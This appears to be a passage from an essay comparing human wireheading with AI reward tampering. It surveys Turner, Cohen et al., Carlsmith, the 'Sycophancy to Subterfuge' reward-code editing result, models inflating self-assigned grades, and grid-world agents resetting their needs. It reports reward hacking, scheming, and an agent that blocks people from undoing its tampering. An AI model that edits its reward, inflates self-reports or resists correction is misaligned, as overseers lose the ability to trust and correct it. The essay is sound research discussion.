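All these arguments depend on an assumption about the agent's goal. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people too readily assume the goal is to get reward. In common training methods, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations came just before the reward. The network need not represent this number, let alone pursue it.

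Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens habits such as grabbing rubbish in the middle of the robot's view. If the robot later learns how the button works and considers pressing it, it has no particular reason to do so, because nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about the button. It might even avoid the button if it foresaw that pressing it would change what it cared about.

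People fit this argument fairly well. Someone who has never had a wire in the head doesn't crave one, and the woman with the dial began using it compulsively only after she discovered what the current did. But the robot could lose its protection in the same way. If it leaned on the button by accident during training, the reward would make it more likely to do so again.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses. Its reward may be the number on the box or whatever number the camera reads. A capable agent would want to know which, and it could easily test this by holding a piece of paper with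 a "1" on it in front of the camera. If it then received a reward of 1, it would want to keep the paper there permanently. People might take the paper away, so it would also have a reason to stop them, and Cohen and his colleagues think this would probably end in catastrophe.

Cohen and his colleagues assume an agent that plans to get reward and forms hypotheses about where it comes from. Turner denies that ordinary training reliably produces such an agent. If Turner is right, most trained systems would have no reason to try the experiment with the paper. If a system does come to plan for reward, the argument about the camera is hard to reject, unless tampering has serious drawbacks for the system or it is strongly inclined to believe that its reward is what the box shows, not what the camera sees.

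Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) later described how training might produce such a planner. It considers models that understand how their training works and aim at reward for that reason. They would earn high reward even where that required departing from the intended task, so training could favour them over models with more innocent aims.

An experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues gives this some support. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), they trained a language model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattery, and then gave it a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. Since nobody had rewarded the model for editing that code, it had learned something more general than the specific ways of cheating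 it was trained on. But it edited the code too rarely to be called a dedicated reward-seeker.

Another result supports Turner's view that reward doesn't fully determine what a system learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues asked a model to cheat on programming tests, discarded every answer in which it had cheated, and trained it on the honest ones. It then cheated more often than before, even without being asked to. The honest answers apparently contained some of the reasoning that the request had prompted, and training strengthened it.

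### Models that mark their own work

In November 2025, Africa and Ting tested the simplest kind of tampering, in which a model gives itself a grade. They used two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

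The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, an outside measure of quality set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third used the same instructions, so any difference between them had to come from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while their measured quality was about 0.05. When the outside measure set the reward, reward and quality were both about 0.20. The gap between self-awarded grades and real quality was 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Africa and Ting suspect that models start inflating their grades sooner on tasks with no clear right answer, because honest work earns reward less reliably on those tasks.

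Much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. The model overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grade had no effect on its reward, so the link to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92. The poor summaries are also limited evidence that the model preferred grades to work. Once the grade was the reward, nothing in the training favoured a good summary over a bad one, so quality could slip without any such preference. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

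The study doesn't settle whether models trained with reward come to want it. The models had to produce a grade in every round, so they were bound to try high ones, and training strengthened those directly. Turner's account predicts this result as readily as the rival one does. A better test would be to train a model this way, then move the source of its reward and see whether the model looks for it. Keeping the grade separate from the reward removed the extra inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it realised that they affected people's trust in it.

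### A reset button for needs

Metoyer asked in November 2026 whether a reward that runs out would be safer. His agents lived in a small grid world, where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. As well as a reward for reaching the goal, they got one for relieving three artificial needs: to see new views, to pick something up and to open a door. The needs, h₁, h₂ and h₃, grew slowly over time. Together they made up a drive, D, and the reward at each step was the fall in D:

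D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

Each need began at 0.5, which made the starting drive 0.75. An agent lost reward as its needs grew and gained it as it relieved them, so it could collect at most 0.75 from this source over a whole episode.

He then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this action and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and in all 20 without it.

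The agents that gave up on the task got less reward than they could have. A failed episode could earn at most 0.75, but on every layout Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The learning method failed to find this better plan. In Africa and Ting's proof, by contrast, tampering does earn more reward than doing the task.

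The agents did not behave like Olds's rats either. Depending on the setting, they used the reset on 6 to 27 per cent of steps. Choosing at random among their seven actions would have given 14 per cent. They mostly wandered almost at random with their needs nearly satisfied, more like Frederik Pohl's contented gum-chewers than Niven's man in the armchair. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that frequent small reliefs drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

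A small charge for each reset changed this, in a set of 20 runs at each price:

| Charge per reset | Runs that learned the task | Steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 | 0% |
| No reset available | 20 | – |

Metoyer had preregistered a prediction of only 3 successes at a charge of 0.1. Agents with no artificial needs succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, so artificial needs helped when agents had to satisfy them properly but hurt when agents could reset them without charge.

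Metoyer reserves "farming" for a separate exploit, in which agents without the reset repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve one need. When the needs grew quickly, 18 of 20 runs ended in farming in the first task, but none did in the second. Farming is a case of bad specification, since the agent actually picks up the key each time. He tested only two simple tasks and one learning method, so another system could need a very different penalty.

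Metoyer's reward ran out, unlike the current in the argument about motivational collapse, but the work stopped anyway. So a limit on reward does not by itself protect other activities.

### How far the comparison with people goes

In the artificial cases, as in the human one, the central feature is that the signal continues without the thing it was meant to track. The artificial cases also respond to some of the same conditions. Metoyer's charge had roughly the same effect as foot shocks on the Geneva mice. However, all 20 of his runs recovered, while some of the mice continued despite the shocks.

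The biggest difference is that an artificial agent need not feel anything. When Africa and Ting's training program computed a reward, it compared the number with a running average and adjusted the model's weights. This reinforcement works the same way whether or not the model experiences anything. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a machine could do without pleasure and pain. If it slipped on a banana peel, it could work out which of its habits had made it look away and deliberately weaken them. The philosophical case for wireheading rests on the good feeling, so it does not support a program giving itself full marks. The evidence about craving is also hard to apply, because H59 craved nothing.

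The timing of reward also differs. A person's brain keeps learning from the current for as long as the wire is in place, but many language models receive reward only during training. Afterwards they act on the habits that training left, so a model may inflate its grades for years without being rewarded for it.

A human wirehead who neglects himself damages his own body, but an artificial agent that neglects its task usually harms only the people who wanted the task done. Brian Tomasik notes that evolution works against wireheading. Developers exert a similar pressure when they discard systems that have stopped working, but they can discard only those they notice, so the pressure also favours systems that tamper discreetly and still appear to work.

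Niven's Owen Jennison starves because the current leaves him no interest in the next day. Ring and Orseau's reward-maximising agent, by contrast, looks ahead, and once the delusion box gives it the highest reward at every step, its total can fall only if the supply ends. They showed that under reasonable conditions it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive.
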